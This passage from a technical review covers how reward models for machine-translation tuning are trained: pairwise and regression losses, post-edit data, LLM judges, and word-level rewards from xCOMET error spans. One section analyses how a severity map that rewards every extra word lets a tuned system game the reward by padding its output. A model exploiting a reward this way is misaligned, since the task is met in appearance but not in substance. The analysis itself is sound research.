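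After training, a calibration step converts each reward to a score between 0 and 1 by computing $\sigma(r/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how steep the curve is. Tan and Monz divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 bins and choose, for each language pair, the temperature that spreads the scores most evenly over them. For the English–German translations, this was 1.8. Rewards of 4.09 and 5.00, which the plain logistic function would turn into 0.984 and 0.993, became 0.907 and 0.941. The procedure uses no human labels, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the translation is good.

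The ablation, which adds one component at a time, used a 2-billion-parameter model and the WMT 2022 MQM data for three language pairs. System accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people. Segment accuracy is the same measure for pairs of translations of one source, with added credit for recognising ties.

| Training | System accuracy | Segment accuracy | Average | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
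|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss only | 79.6% | 52.2% | 65.9% | 17.18 | 5.37 |
| With range penalty | 90.9% | 54.9% | 72.9% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With penalty and margin | 89.8% | 55.2% | 72.5% | 1.93 | 0.63 |
| With penalty, margin and calibration | 90.5% | 55.9% | 73.2% | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The range penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement, most of it at system level. One likely reason is that a system's score is an average over many segments, which a few extreme rewards can dominate. The evidence for the margin is much weaker. It raised segment accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered system accuracy by 1.1 and slightly lowered the average.

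Calibration can't change the order of two translations, because the logistic function always rises, so it helps at segment level only by changing which scores are close enough to count as a tie. It can change the order of systems, because averaging the converted scores isn't the same as converting the average. Segment-level results matter more for a reward model, and all the additions together improved them by 3.7 points.

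### Are pairs better than ratings?

Tan and Monz argue that human ratings are noisy and inconsistent, so a model learns more reliably from which translation is better than from the exact scores. In regression, the alternative, the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. They compared ReMedy, their model trained on pairs, with COMET-22-DA, a regression metric built on the same base model, XLM-R-Large. On the WMT 2022 MQM data, ReMedy's accuracy was 85.8% at the system level and 55.4% at the segment level, compared with 82.8% and 54.5% for COMET-22-DA. The paper's text reports gains of 2.6 and 0.9 points, although the system-level figures differ by 3.0.

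On crowdsourced ratings for 13 other language pairs, ReMedy's lead was only 0.2 points at each level. The comparison with COMET also tests more than the loss, because COMET computes separate representations of the source, translation and reference, whereas ReMedy reads them together as one text. Among larger models, the advantage at segment level nearly disappears. The 9-billion-parameter ReMedy reached 58.9%, and MetricX-XXL, a 13-billion-parameter regression metric, reached 58.8%.

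*PEAR* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison between two sets of models that used the same base models, training data and settings. One set scored one translation at a time. The other read two translations together and predicted the direction and size of the difference between their human ratings. On a combined measure of system and segment accuracy for WMT 2024, the pairwise version scored 69.4 against 68.6 with the smaller base model, and 69.8 against 69.0 with the larger one.

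The gain of 0.8 points is consistent but small. It doesn't come from the Bradley–Terry loss, because the *PEAR* models instead learn by regression on rating differences, which lets them train on ties and near-ties. Part of the gain may come from giving the model both translations at once. Using such a model as a reward requires holding one translation fixed and scoring every candidate against it. The fixed translation can be a human reference, and the metric's standing changed little when a very weak system supplied the fixed translations instead.

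Relative labels are not necessarily less noisy than ratings. In agreement studies by Kreutzer and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, simply choosing the better translation was hardly more reliable than judging translations one at a time. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of label. The model trained by regression on ratings, which were adjusted for each rater's habits, correlated more strongly with an edit-based error measure than the Bradley–Terry model trained on choices, though the dataset was small.

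ReMedy builds its pairs from the same ratings that regression would use, not from human comparisons, and subtracting one rating from another can't remove the random errors in either. ReMedy's lead more plausibly comes from discarding the least reliable information when it converts ratings to pairs. The conversion removes pairs with close direct assessment scores and cancels the strictness of an annotator who scored both translations. Rating errors also affect the loss less. If an annotator gives a translation 50 points too few, regression trains the model to reproduce the wrong number, and its squared error gives large deviations the most weight. The Bradley–Terry loss without a margin is unaffected as long as the order of the pair stays the same.

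### Human translations against machine translations

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, avoided the cost of professional annotation by assuming that a good human translation is better than a machine translation. They matched English and Chinese editions of books by chapter and then by paragraph, which gave 60,000 training samples, and added 30,000 sentences from another corpus of human translations. They paired each professional translation, as the better version, with the output of the system they wanted to improve, and trained the reward model on these pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

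Human judges preferred the system tuned with this reward more often than the untuned one. In one of the two directions between English and Chinese, the tuned system won 38% of the comparisons on WMT 2023 texts and lost 32%, with the rest tied. On a second test set it won 56% and lost 26%. The results for other languages were less convincing. For those, Xu and colleagues took the human translations from United Nations documents and used GPT-4 and a QE model as judges. For English–French, GPT-4 preferred the untuned system on WMT texts, by 51% to 43%, while the QE model preferred the tuned one by 54% to 42%.

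The base model used by Xu and colleagues had received extra training on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, and GPT-4's evaluation was much more favourable for Chinese, at 55% to 40%. They conclude that a reward model must be strong in a language to detect subtle differences in quality.

Human translations aren't always better than machine translations. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) describes a study in which raters corrected specialised translations without knowing where they came from. For German–English, they changed 37 of 150 machine-translated segments. For German–Italian, they changed more of the human segments than the machine ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Labelling the human translation as better would often be wrong for such texts, because the machine translation is better or the two are equally good. These errors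 may be more common now, since machine translation has improved since 2020.

Even when the human version is better, the model may learn the wrong thing from the labels. Literary translators rearrange and condense sentences, so a reward model can tell the two versions apart by style and give high scores to free translation even when the freedom doesn't improve the result. The pairs also leave out the comparisons that tuning needs. If the human translation were "Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 14 days", A, B, C and D would each lose to it, and A, which is missing an "s", would get the same label as D, which is in French. Any ranking of the four would depend on how the model generalises.

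### Post-edits against the original output

Post-editing gives a more direct reason to trust the label. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an editor who corrects a machine translation intends the new version to be better. The preference therefore exists before the second text does, whereas in ordinary preference data an annotator chooses between two finished texts. Agencies already post-edit translations before publication, so the pairs cost nothing extra to produce, but the agencies usually discard the machine's version.

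These pairs are also very specific. If an editor changes "freezer" to "refrigerator" in B, the two versions differ in one word, so a reward model can't pick the better one by recognising a general style. As with human translations, though, each pair compares a text only with its own improved version, and there is no label for whether A or B is better. Editors also aim for "good enough", so they may leave minor errors in both versions. They may also change wording that was already correct.

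Better machine output yields fewer pairs because editors leave more of it unchanged. Berger and colleagues used 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian ones from Microsoft's software localisation. Editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. An unchanged translation has no worse version to pair with, so more than half of the Russian data gives no pairs. The editors apparently found these translations acceptable, but a loss based on pairs can't use that judgement.

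Berger and colleagues trained a translation system on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. They got the best results from supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits followed by training on the preferences. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, this raised the score on one learned metric from 97.01 to 97.57 for German and from 93.55 to 94.76 for Russian. The unchanged translations were still useful in the supervised step. No human judges compared the outputs, so the gains show only an improvement in metric scores.

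### Pairs for single tokens

An existing metric can also do the labelling, which costs almost nothing and works for any text, but the new model may learn the metric's mistakes. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), annotators checked the labels that automatic metrics had given to 200 English–Spanish pairs. They scored the translations without knowing which one the metrics had chosen. They agreed with the metrics on 112 pairs, preferred the rejected translation in 66 and scored 22 as ties. Excluding ties, they agreed with the metrics 63% of the time.

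Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, use metric labels to create preferences between single tokens. Suppose a translation system has written "Store the opened bottle in the" and its two most probable next words are "refrigerator" and "freezer". The procedure has the following steps:

1. The system completes the sentence three times after each of the two words.
2. COMETKiwi, a QE model, scores all six translations.
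3. The average of the three scores becomes the value of each word. If "refrigerator" averages 0.85 and "freezer" 0.78, "refrigerator" wins.
4. The winning word joins the text, and the procedure repeats at the next position until the sentence ends.

Each preference pair takes one completion from each side, and both translations begin with the same words. Feng and colleagues keep a pair only if its scores differ by 0.04 to 0.4. The method assumes that COMETKiwi scores the completions correctly and that three completions are enough to judge a word. If COMETKiwi did not distinguish a refrigerator from a freezer, chance differences in the rest of the sentence would determine the label.

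A language model then trains on the pairs. The reward for a token is $\beta \log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the model's probabilities for that token before and after training and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training raised the probability of "refrigerator" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowered that of "freezer" from 0.3 to 0.15, their rewards would be about 0.018 and −0.069.

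On held-out token pairs, the best model picked the better token 66.0% of the time. The same model trained on ordinary pairs, whose translations don't share a beginning, was right 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. COMETKiwi provided both the training labels and the correct answers for this test, so the figures measure agreement with COMETKiwi rather than with people.

Feng and colleagues also scored whole translations by adding up the token rewards, weighted by position. The model was right on 86.3% of pairs that shared a beginning but on only 62.8% of arbitrary pairs, where the larger version of MT-RANKER reached 77.8%. They suspect that noisy partial translations among the arbitrary pairs caused the drop. Training only on pairs with a shared beginning may also have contributed. Candidates that a system samples independently during tuning often diverge within the first few words,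 so they are more like the arbitrary pairs.

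## Training a model to predict a quality score

Regression trains a reward model to predict the human rating or penalty itself, so the model's scores keep the scale of the labels. A model trained on pairs instead learns how far apart two translations of the same source are, and its scores have no fixed zero. Most translation metrics use regression, so a developer can often download a reward model instead of training one.

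The model takes the source, the candidate and, if there is one, a reference. A pretrained multilingual encoder turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Many designs average these vectors and pass the result through a small network, the regression head, which outputs one number. For $N$ translations with human scores $h_i$, training minimises the mean squared error:

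$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i)-h_i\big)^2$$

If the model predicts a penalty of 3 for B, whose label is 5, B adds 4 to the sum. If it predicts 15 for D, whose label is 25, D adds 100.

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label for similar translations. If half the annotators gave 25 for a translation in the wrong language and half gave 5, the model would learn to predict 15. Averaging removes random errors if there are enough examples. To limit the influence of badly wrong labels, *PEAR* used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but linearly beyond a set limit, and got better results than with squared error.

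### COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX

| Metric | Base model | Uses a reference? | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | XLM-RoBERTa, 560 million parameters | Yes | DA ratings |
| CometKiwi | InfoXLM, 560 million (later versions are larger) | No | DA ratings |
| xCOMET | XLM-RoBERTa, 3.5 or 10.7 billion | Optional | DA ratings and MQM |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Optional | DA ratings, then DA ratings and MQM |

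The 2023 version of CometKiwi was trained on more than 940,000 examples in 38 language pairs, according to Sindhujan and colleagues. xCOMET scores the sentence and also marks error spans.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of the four. The model is Gemma 3, Google's open language model, with a regression head in place of text generation. Its input includes the names of both languages and a line specifying whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score.

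Training has two stages because DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs but come mostly from non-experts, while MQM penalties come from professionals but cover only seven. The first stage uses DA ratings converted to z-scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Juraska and colleagues then average the z-scores for each segment, reverse their sign and clip them to between −1 and 1. If a rater with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 20 gave A to D the ratings 90, 50, 40 and 0, the training targets would be −1 for A and 1 for each of the others, so this stage wouldn't teach the model that D is worse than B.

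The second stage mixes MQM penalties and raw DA ratings in equal parts, and converts the ratings to the MQM scale. Subtracting each rating from 100 and dividing by 4 would turn the four ratings into 2.5, 12.5, 15 and 25, compared with MQM penalties of 1, 5, 7 and 25. The score-type line specifies which kind of score the model should predict.

Tests on WMT 2024 data support training in two stages, though each figure comes from a single training run. For English–German, a model trained only on DA ratings ordered 50.4% of translation pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% for one trained only on MQM and 55.7% for the full recipe. Across nine language pairs with ESA scores, the figures were much closer, at 54.7%, 54.2% and 55.1% in the same order. For ranking English–Spanish systems, the model trained only on DA ratings was about four points better than the full recipe.

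Neither kind of label covers many disastrous translations, so MetricX also trains on artificial ones. *MetricX-24* (2024) lists an empty string, a fluent reference taken from a different source, and a candidate printed twice. Many of the artificial examples carry the maximum penalty of 25. Others present a reference as the candidate, to teach the model to give it a perfect score. A developer worried about output like D could add artificial examples that pair German sources with French translations. The language names in MetricX-25's input may also help, although Juraska and colleagues added them mainly so that the model could tell when untranslated text is appropriate and handle translation between dialects.

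### Turning a penalty into a reward

Tuning raises the reward, so a penalty $p$ needs its sign reversed. Rescaling and clipping at a limit $c$ then give a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\min(\max(p,0),\,c)}{c}$$

Clipping is useful even with $c=25$, because a regression head can output numbers outside the range of its labels. MetricX-25 scores can also exceed 25 by design, since long passages can contain more than 25 points of errors.

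The limit affects which translations tuning makes more probable. Many tuning methods subtract the average reward of all the candidates for a source from each candidate's reward. If the result, called the candidate's advantage, is positive, the method makes that candidate more probable.

| | Penalty | Reward, limit 25 | Advantage | Reward, limit 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.96 | +0.34 | 0.90 | +0.48 |
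| B | 5 | 0.80 | +0.18 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| C | 7 | 0.72 | +0.10 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| D | 25 | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.00 | −0.43 |

With a limit of 25, D lowers the average so much that tuning would encourage C, even though a patient following C would store a broken bottle. With a limit of 10, C falls below the average, but every translation with 10 or more penalty points gets the same reward, so training can't reward a system for improving from terrible to bad. Using MetricX-25 to predict an ESA score might avoid this. If its predictions matched the invented ratings, the rewards would be 0.90, 0.50, 0.40 and 0, which puts C slightly below the average and still gives it a higher reward than D. B remains above the average in all three versions. Dividing by a constant has no effect by itself if the tuning method also divides advantages by their standard deviation.

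### Acceptance as a reward

With accept-or-reject labels, the same network can be trained as a classifier. It outputs a number $z$, and $\sigma(z)$ is the probability $P$ that an annotator accepts the translation. The loss is $-\log P$ for an accepted translation and $-\log(1-P)$ for a rejected one. Solving $P=\sigma(z)$ for $z$ gives the log-odds of acceptance:

$$z = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Either $P$ or $z$ could serve as the reward. To compare them, suppose an annotator judges a translation's penalty $p$ with some random error and accepts the translation if the judged penalty is below a cut-off $k$. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread $s$, then

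$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-p}{s}\right) \quad\text{and so}\quad z = \frac{k-p}{s}$$

The log-odds therefore fall by the same amount for every penalty point. The next table uses a spread of 2. The strict cut-off of 2 falls between A and B, and the lenient cut-off of 6 falls between B and C.

| | Penalty | Accepted, cut-off 6 | Log-odds | Accepted, cut-off 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 92% | 2.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
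| B | 5 | 62% | 0.5 | 18% | −1.5 |
| C | 7 | 38% | −0.5 | 8% | −2.5 |
| D | 25 | under 0.01% | −9.5 | under 0.01% | −11.5 |

The probability changes fastest near the cut-off. B and C differ by 24 percentage points when the cut-off lies between them but by about 11 when it is stricter. Using the probability as a reward would therefore give the strongest incentive to improve translations that are nearly acceptable and hardly any to improve very good or very bad ones. The log-odds of B and C differ by 1 in both cases. Changing the cut-off shifts all four log-odds by 2, and this shift cancels out when tuning compares candidates for the same source.

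Labels near the cut-off are also the least repeatable, since 38% of annotators would reject B under the lenient rule. But training depends on this disagreement. If every annotator accepted A and B and rejected C and D, the model couldn't learn that A is better than B, and the log-odds could grow without limit, as with the Bradley–Terry loss. Far from the cut-off, the log-odds depend more on the assumed curve than on data. A value of −9.5 means one acceptance in about 13,000, which no realistic set of labels could confirm. Clipping the log-odds at −4 and 4, which correspond to acceptance rates of about 2% and 98%, would keep such guesses from dominating the training.

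Real labels can be stricter than either cut-off. In a task introduced by WMT (2026), a segment counts as error-free only if annotators rated it at least 85 and marked no errors. A to D would all fail, A because of "14 day". The organisers warn that the threshold of 85 depends on how people annotated the data and may not suit other scores. When Garland and Berger (2026) built a scorer for the task in *Pterodactyl*, they therefore looked for one that stayed accurate over a wide range of thresholds, even if another was slightly more accurate at its best threshold.

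### Scoring with and without a reference

The same MetricX-25 model can score translations with or without a reference, so the two settings can be compared directly. On WMT 2024 data, adding the reference raised segment accuracy from 54.8% to 55.5% for English–German and from 56.7% to 57.7% for Japanese–Chinese, but lowered it from 69.3% to 69.1% for English–Spanish. A reward that needs no reference can be used to train on any source text, which is worth the small loss of accuracy.

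The gap is wider between the older metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces WMT 2026 correlations between differences in a metric's scores and differences in human scores. The correlation was 0.61 for COMET-22, which uses a reference, and 0.43 for CometKiwi, which doesn't. But the two metrics also differ in other ways, and the references were unusual. According to WMT (2026), they were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with the reference, reached 0.60, perhaps because candidates and references often came from similar systems.

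### Asking a language model for a score

A general language model can score translations without training on quality labels. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 the source, the translation and optionally a reference. They used a prompt called GEMBA to have it rate the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). With references, GPT-4 put 89.8% of system pairs in the right order, compared with 85.0% for the best trained metric. On single segments, it was no better than the best trained metrics.

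One reason may be that GPT-4 used few distinct scores. When it had no reference translation, about 60% of its scores were exactly 95. If scores for different candidates were independent, four candidates would all get 95 about 13% of the time, and the actual rate would be higher because some sources are easy to translate. Such a group provides no training signal because every advantage is zero.

Newer large language models have caught up with reference-based metrics at scoring single segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported that large language models were strong at ranking systems, but that reference-based metrics were still better on single segments. In the WMT 2026 results, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a segment-level correlation of 0.74 without references, well ahead of COMET-22 and of xCOMET (0.54).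 A scorer using the older Llama 3.3 reached only 0.51, so the choice of language model matters a great deal.

Other prompts ask for a list of errors before the score. TransRubric, the tool released with *Hy-MT3*, has a language model list each error's type and severity, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Hy-MT3* tested it with Gemini 3.6 Flash and got a segment-level correlation of 0.744, against 0.736 for the WMT entry that used the same model. At system level, TransRubric got 0.920 and the WMT entry 0.924. Listing errors therefore seems to add little accuracy, though it shows the reasons for a score.

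The Tencent team used two other language models as judges to score 651 translations ten times each. The scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across ten human annotators. This comparison favours the models because it sets repeated runs of the same judges against ten different people. Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong if a judge makes the same mistake each time, such as overlooking "freezer".

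Cost is the main obstacle to using these scorers during tuning. Garland and Berger designed theirs to be cheap by asking GPT-5.4 only for scores, without an error list or reasoning, and by including up to 20 segments in each request. Scoring the WMT 2026 test set still took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. An evaluation campaign does this once, but tuning on 20,000 sources with eight candidates each requires 160,000 scores for every pass through the data.

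A developer can instead use a language model to label translations once, then train a small regression model on the labels. *PEAR* tests this with error annotations from GPT-4.1-mini for language pairs that had no MQM data. Adding these annotations to the training data of ordinary single-score models raised the average of system and segment accuracy by 0.4 points at both 560 million and 3.5 billion parameters.

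### Models that explain the errors they score

ALOPE-RL, which Sindhujan and colleagues published in February 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train the scorer itself. The scorer is a language model with at most 4 billion parameters. It lists the types of error it finds, writes a description of about 100 words and gives a score from 0 to 100. It produces four such answers for each translation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

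In the version that worked best, 30% of the reward depends on the distance between the model's score and the human one, and another 30% on whether both fall in the same band, such as 31–50. Near misses earn partial credit. A further 25% depends on naming the right error types and 15% on following the output format. Suppose the model gives translation B a 60, people gave it 50, and the model correctly names a mistranslation. The distance part earns 0.9 and the band part 0.5, because 60 is in the next band, so the total is 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.82. With a score of 55, the total would be about 0.96. DeepSeek-V3 derived the correct error types from the annotators' written remarks.

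On English–Malayalam, ALOPE-RL's scores had a rank correlation of 0.571 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for CometKiwi and 0.352 for xCOMET. But ALOPE-RL's prompt included the annotators' remarks on the translation it was scoring. With the same remarks and no further training, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.562, which was not statistically significantly different from ALOPE-RL's result. Without remarks, ALOPE-RL's correlation fell to 0.241, below the 0.277 of the same base model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

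The result without remarks is the relevant one for a reward model, because nobody has commented on the candidates that a system produces during tuning. Training ALOPE-RL takes only 4,000 examples, at most 100 update steps, and one or two A100 GPUs. Scoring is slower than with a regression metric, which needs one pass through the network, because ALOPE-RL generates an explanation token by token before the score.

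### Choosing between regression and pairs

Sometimes the available labels determine the training method. Post-edits and pairs of human and machine translations of the same source show which translation is better but don't give a score, so they require a pairwise loss. Projects with only one rated translation per source need regression, or a classifier if the labels are accept-or-reject.

Regression has an advantage when rewards must be comparable across source sentences, for example when dropping every training sentence whose best candidate scores below a threshold. But the same score may reflect different quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that their scores were biased between languages. Adjusting each language's score distribution reduced this bias.

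When quality labels are noisy, training on pairs of translations is better than training on individual scores mainly if the same person judged both translations in a pair, because differences in strictness between annotators then cancel out. The advantage is smaller when annotators already agree, as in the Malayalam data, where the average rank correlation between annotators was 0.92.

Where both methods are possible, the training data may matter more than the choice between them. In the matched comparison in *PEAR*, reading two translations together gained only 0.8 points over scoring them separately. The paper's smaller single-score model, trained on DA ratings and then MQM, was 4.6 points ahead of CometKiwi, which has the same base model and also scores one translation at a time without a reference.

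## Rewarding individual words from marked errors

A single score for a whole translation doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. *PAMT* (2026) points out that GRPO, a tuning method that compares candidates for the same source, gives every token of a candidate the same advantage. Translation B, "Store the opened bottle in the freezer and use it up within 14 days", has only one wrong word, "freezer". With a penalty limit of 25, B's advantage over the average of A to D was +0.18, so an update would make "freezer" more probable along with the other words. Against better competitors, B's advantage would be negative, and the update would also make correct words such as "Store the opened bottle" less probable.

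This is the credit assignment problem. Training still works, because over many candidates, translations with "freezer" score lower on average than those with "refrigerator". But longer texts require more candidates, since errors elsewhere also affect the score. Marked error spans could reduce the number needed by showing directly which words are wrong.

### Training on errors that people marked

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten people, most of them students of translation or interpreting, work through English–German translations of TED talks. For some sentences they marked the wrong words, and for others they corrected the translation, which took about five times as long. The team then tuned the translation system on roughly 1,000 marked sentences by maximising

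$$\sum_{t} \delta_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\delta_t$ is −0.5 for a marked word and 0.5 for any other. A positive weight makes a word more probable after the words before it, and a negative weight makes it less probable.

BLEU rose from 23.9 to 24.6, as much as with a similar number of corrected sentences. Marking words at random gave 24.1, so the human marks were informative. Their exact position mattered much less, since BLEU still reached 24.5 when Kreutzer and colleagues gave all the words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of marked words. One reason may be that the marks were unreliable. Agreement on how much of a sentence to mark had an alpha of only 0.20, compared with 0.54 for corrections. Human raters preferred the tuned system's translation in 43% of cases and the original system's in 36%.

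Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, had far more data, about 59,000 translations with MQM annotations from WMT 2020 and 2021. They noticed that not every token in an error span deserves blame. Suppose the system splits "freezer" into "free" and "zer". Once it has written "free", "zer" is the right way to continue, and the mistake lies in "free". Their loss therefore applies to the probability of the whole span:

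$$L_{\text{span}} = -w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

Here $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the token probabilities and $w$ is the MQM penalty, with a maximum of 5. If "free" has a probability of 0.4 and "zer" 0.95, the span has a probability of 0.38 and the loss is 2.39. Lowering "free" to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.50 without changing the probability of "zer". Words before the first error get ordinary supervised training. The method ignores correct words after that error because an improved system shouldn't make the error.

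For English–German, Zhang and colleagues' method lowered the average penalty predicted by MetricX-23 from 4.20 for the untuned system to 2.94. Supervised fine-tuning on the same translations reached 3.57, and training on preference pairs made from the translations' MQM scores reached 3.79. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their method that only distinguished translations with errors from those without. When both versions could also use reference translations, this simpler version reached 3.16 and the version with error spans reached 2.88. For Chinese–English, the scores were almost equal, at 3.99 and 3.97. MetricX-23 had been trained on these annotations, but an older COMET metric that had not been trained on them also gave better scores to the version with spans. No human evaluators compared the outputs.

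### Predicting where the errors are

Tuning on newly sampled candidates needs a program to find the errors. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) describes a metric that finds them and also gives the translation an overall score. A classifier labels each word piece of the translation as OK, minor, major or critical. Adjacent pieces with error labels form a span, which takes the worst label among them. Most words in the training data are correct, so a model could do well by labelling everything OK. To discourage this, the loss gives an OK piece a weight of 0.08, compared with about 0.5 for a piece with an error.

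AutoMQM instead has a large language model list the errors after reading MQM-style instructions and a few annotated examples. Juraska and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, GemSpanEval, to write such lists. Since a list quotes the erroneous words, software has to find them in the translation. In the WMT 2024 English–German annotations, 21% of the marked spans are strings that occur more than once. If a model flagged "the" in translation A, for example, the quote could match either of two words. GemSpanEval therefore also quotes the neighbouring words when a span isn't unique.

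### From severities to rewards

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, use xCOMET's spans as rewards. The procedure for each source text is as follows:

1. The translation system writes a complete translation.
2. xCOMET marks error spans in it and gives each a severity.
3. A severity map turns the severity of each word into a number. Words outside the spans count as correct.
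4. All the pieces of a word receive that word's number.
5. The tuning method updates the system, with a separate term in the loss for each token.

The fourth step is necessary because xCOMET and the translation system split words differently. In their 2026 journal version, Ramos and colleagues count a piece of a word as wrong only if its characters overlap an error span, and give it the worst severity if it overlaps several. If a German translation had *Gefrierschrank* (freezer) instead of *Kühlschrank* (refrigerator) and xCOMET marked only *Gefrier*, the earlier rule would penalise the whole word, but the later one could leave *schrank* unpenalised. Both rules count a word three times if the system writes it in three pieces.

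The simplest form of the update uses the formula from the 2020 study of human markings, but replaces $\delta_t$ with the mapped number and the annotated translation with a newly sampled one. The main experiments used PPO, which weights each word by an advantage that also accounts for later rewards.

The standard map follows MQM and gives 0 for a correct word, −1 for a minor error, −5 for a major one and −25 for a critical one. Ramos and colleagues propose 8, 4, 2 and 1 instead. Suppose the system shortens the refrigerator sentence to ten words and writes "Keep the broken bottle in the refrigerator for 14 day." If xCOMET marks "broken" as major and "day" as minor, and each word is a single token, the totals are

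$$\text{standard map: } 8 \times 0 - 5 - 1 = -6$$

$$\text{8–4–2–1 map: } 8 \times 8 + 2 + 4 = 70$$

Without the errors, they would be 0 and 80.

The standard map penalizes long errors more heavily than MQM does. An MQM annotator deducts 5 points for a major error however many words it covers, but the map gives −5 to every word in the span, so a five-word mistranslation loses 25 points. If xCOMET marked all twelve words of the French translation D as critical, the total would be −300. The new map also changes the relative severity of errors. A word in a major error scores 6 points less than a correct word, and one in a minor error scores 4 less, so "day" is treated as two-thirds as bad as "broken", compared with one-fifth under MQM.

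### A reward for extra words

A more basic problem with the 8–4–2–1 map is that every word adds to the total, even one that xCOMET marks as critical, which adds 1. In the ten-word example, changing "broken" to "opened" raises the total from 70 to 76. Adding "Please" at the front without fixing either error raises it from 70 to 78, provided that xCOMET doesn't mark the word as an error. Under the standard map, "Please" would add nothing.

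Ramos and colleagues respond that clipping keeps longer translations from accumulating disproportionately high rewards. Clipping, a part of PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. This limits the size of each step but doesn't change the reward for an extra word. Suppose the system adds an unnecessary word in 10% of cases and the limit is 20%, a common choice. One round could raise the probability to about 12%, and ten rounds in the same direction could raise it to about 62%.

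Other parts of the training probably do more to prevent padding. Ramos and colleagues mention a penalty for moving away from the starting system, and they stop training once the rewards level off. The paper gives no output lengths, but BLEU rose in most of their experiments, and padding usually lowers BLEU because the extra words match nothing in the reference. Severe padding is therefore unlikely, though slight wordiness could go unnoticed.

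Subtracting 8 from every value would remove the incentive. The map would then be 0, −4, −6 and −7, with the same differences between severities and no reward for an extra correct word. Ramos and colleagues did not test this map, so it isn't clear whether their gains depend on the positive values.

### How much the map matters

The experiments covered NLLB, Tower (a language model specialised in translation) and the general language model Gemma 2. Each had supervised fine-tuning first. To compare severity maps, Ramos and colleagues tuned NLLB for English–French on TED talks.

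| Map (correct, minor, major, critical) | Total for the ten-word example | Change for one more correct word | COMET-22 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 6 | +1 | 85.87 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (standard) | −6 | 0 | 85.97 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 206 | +25 | 82.20 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 70 | +8 | 87.17 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | −14 | −1 | 85.90 |

Only one of the five maps improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, which scored 86.01. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of the 8–4–2–1 map to its gradual steps, since abrupt changes in reward can destabilise training. But the last map has steps of the same sizes in the opposite order and brought no gain. The positive values can't be the whole explanation either, because the map that gives 25 for a correct word has no negative values and made the system worse than it was before any tuning. That map also gives the largest reward for extra words,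 so its poor result could be due to padding or to the size of the rewards.

The comparison with sentence-level rewards has a related weakness. A single reward per sentence, calculated from the same xCOMET spans, gave a COMET-22 score of 86.08. Word-level rewards gave 85.97 with the standard map and 87.17 with the new one, so they scored higher than the sentence-level reward only when the map changed too. With REINFORCE, a simpler method than PPO, word-level rewards led by 0.17 points.

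On the WMT 2024 English–German test, word-level rewards beat both kinds of xCOMET sentence reward for all three systems. Tower scored 74.66 on COMET-22 with word-level rewards and 72.73 with the better of the two sentence rewards. Ramos and colleagues expected most of the benefit on long texts, and tried using sentence rewards for short sources and word rewards for long ones. This combination scored 73.20, so word-level rewards seem to help on short texts too, at least according to the metric.

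### A strange fall in chrF

In the English–French experiment, chrF, which measures shared character sequences, fell from 67.59 after supervised fine-tuning to 60.07 with the 8–4–2–1 map. Ramos and colleagues explain that their rewards favour meaning over overlap with the reference, so good translations may use different wording. But BLEU, which also measures overlap, rose from 45.63 to 46.58.

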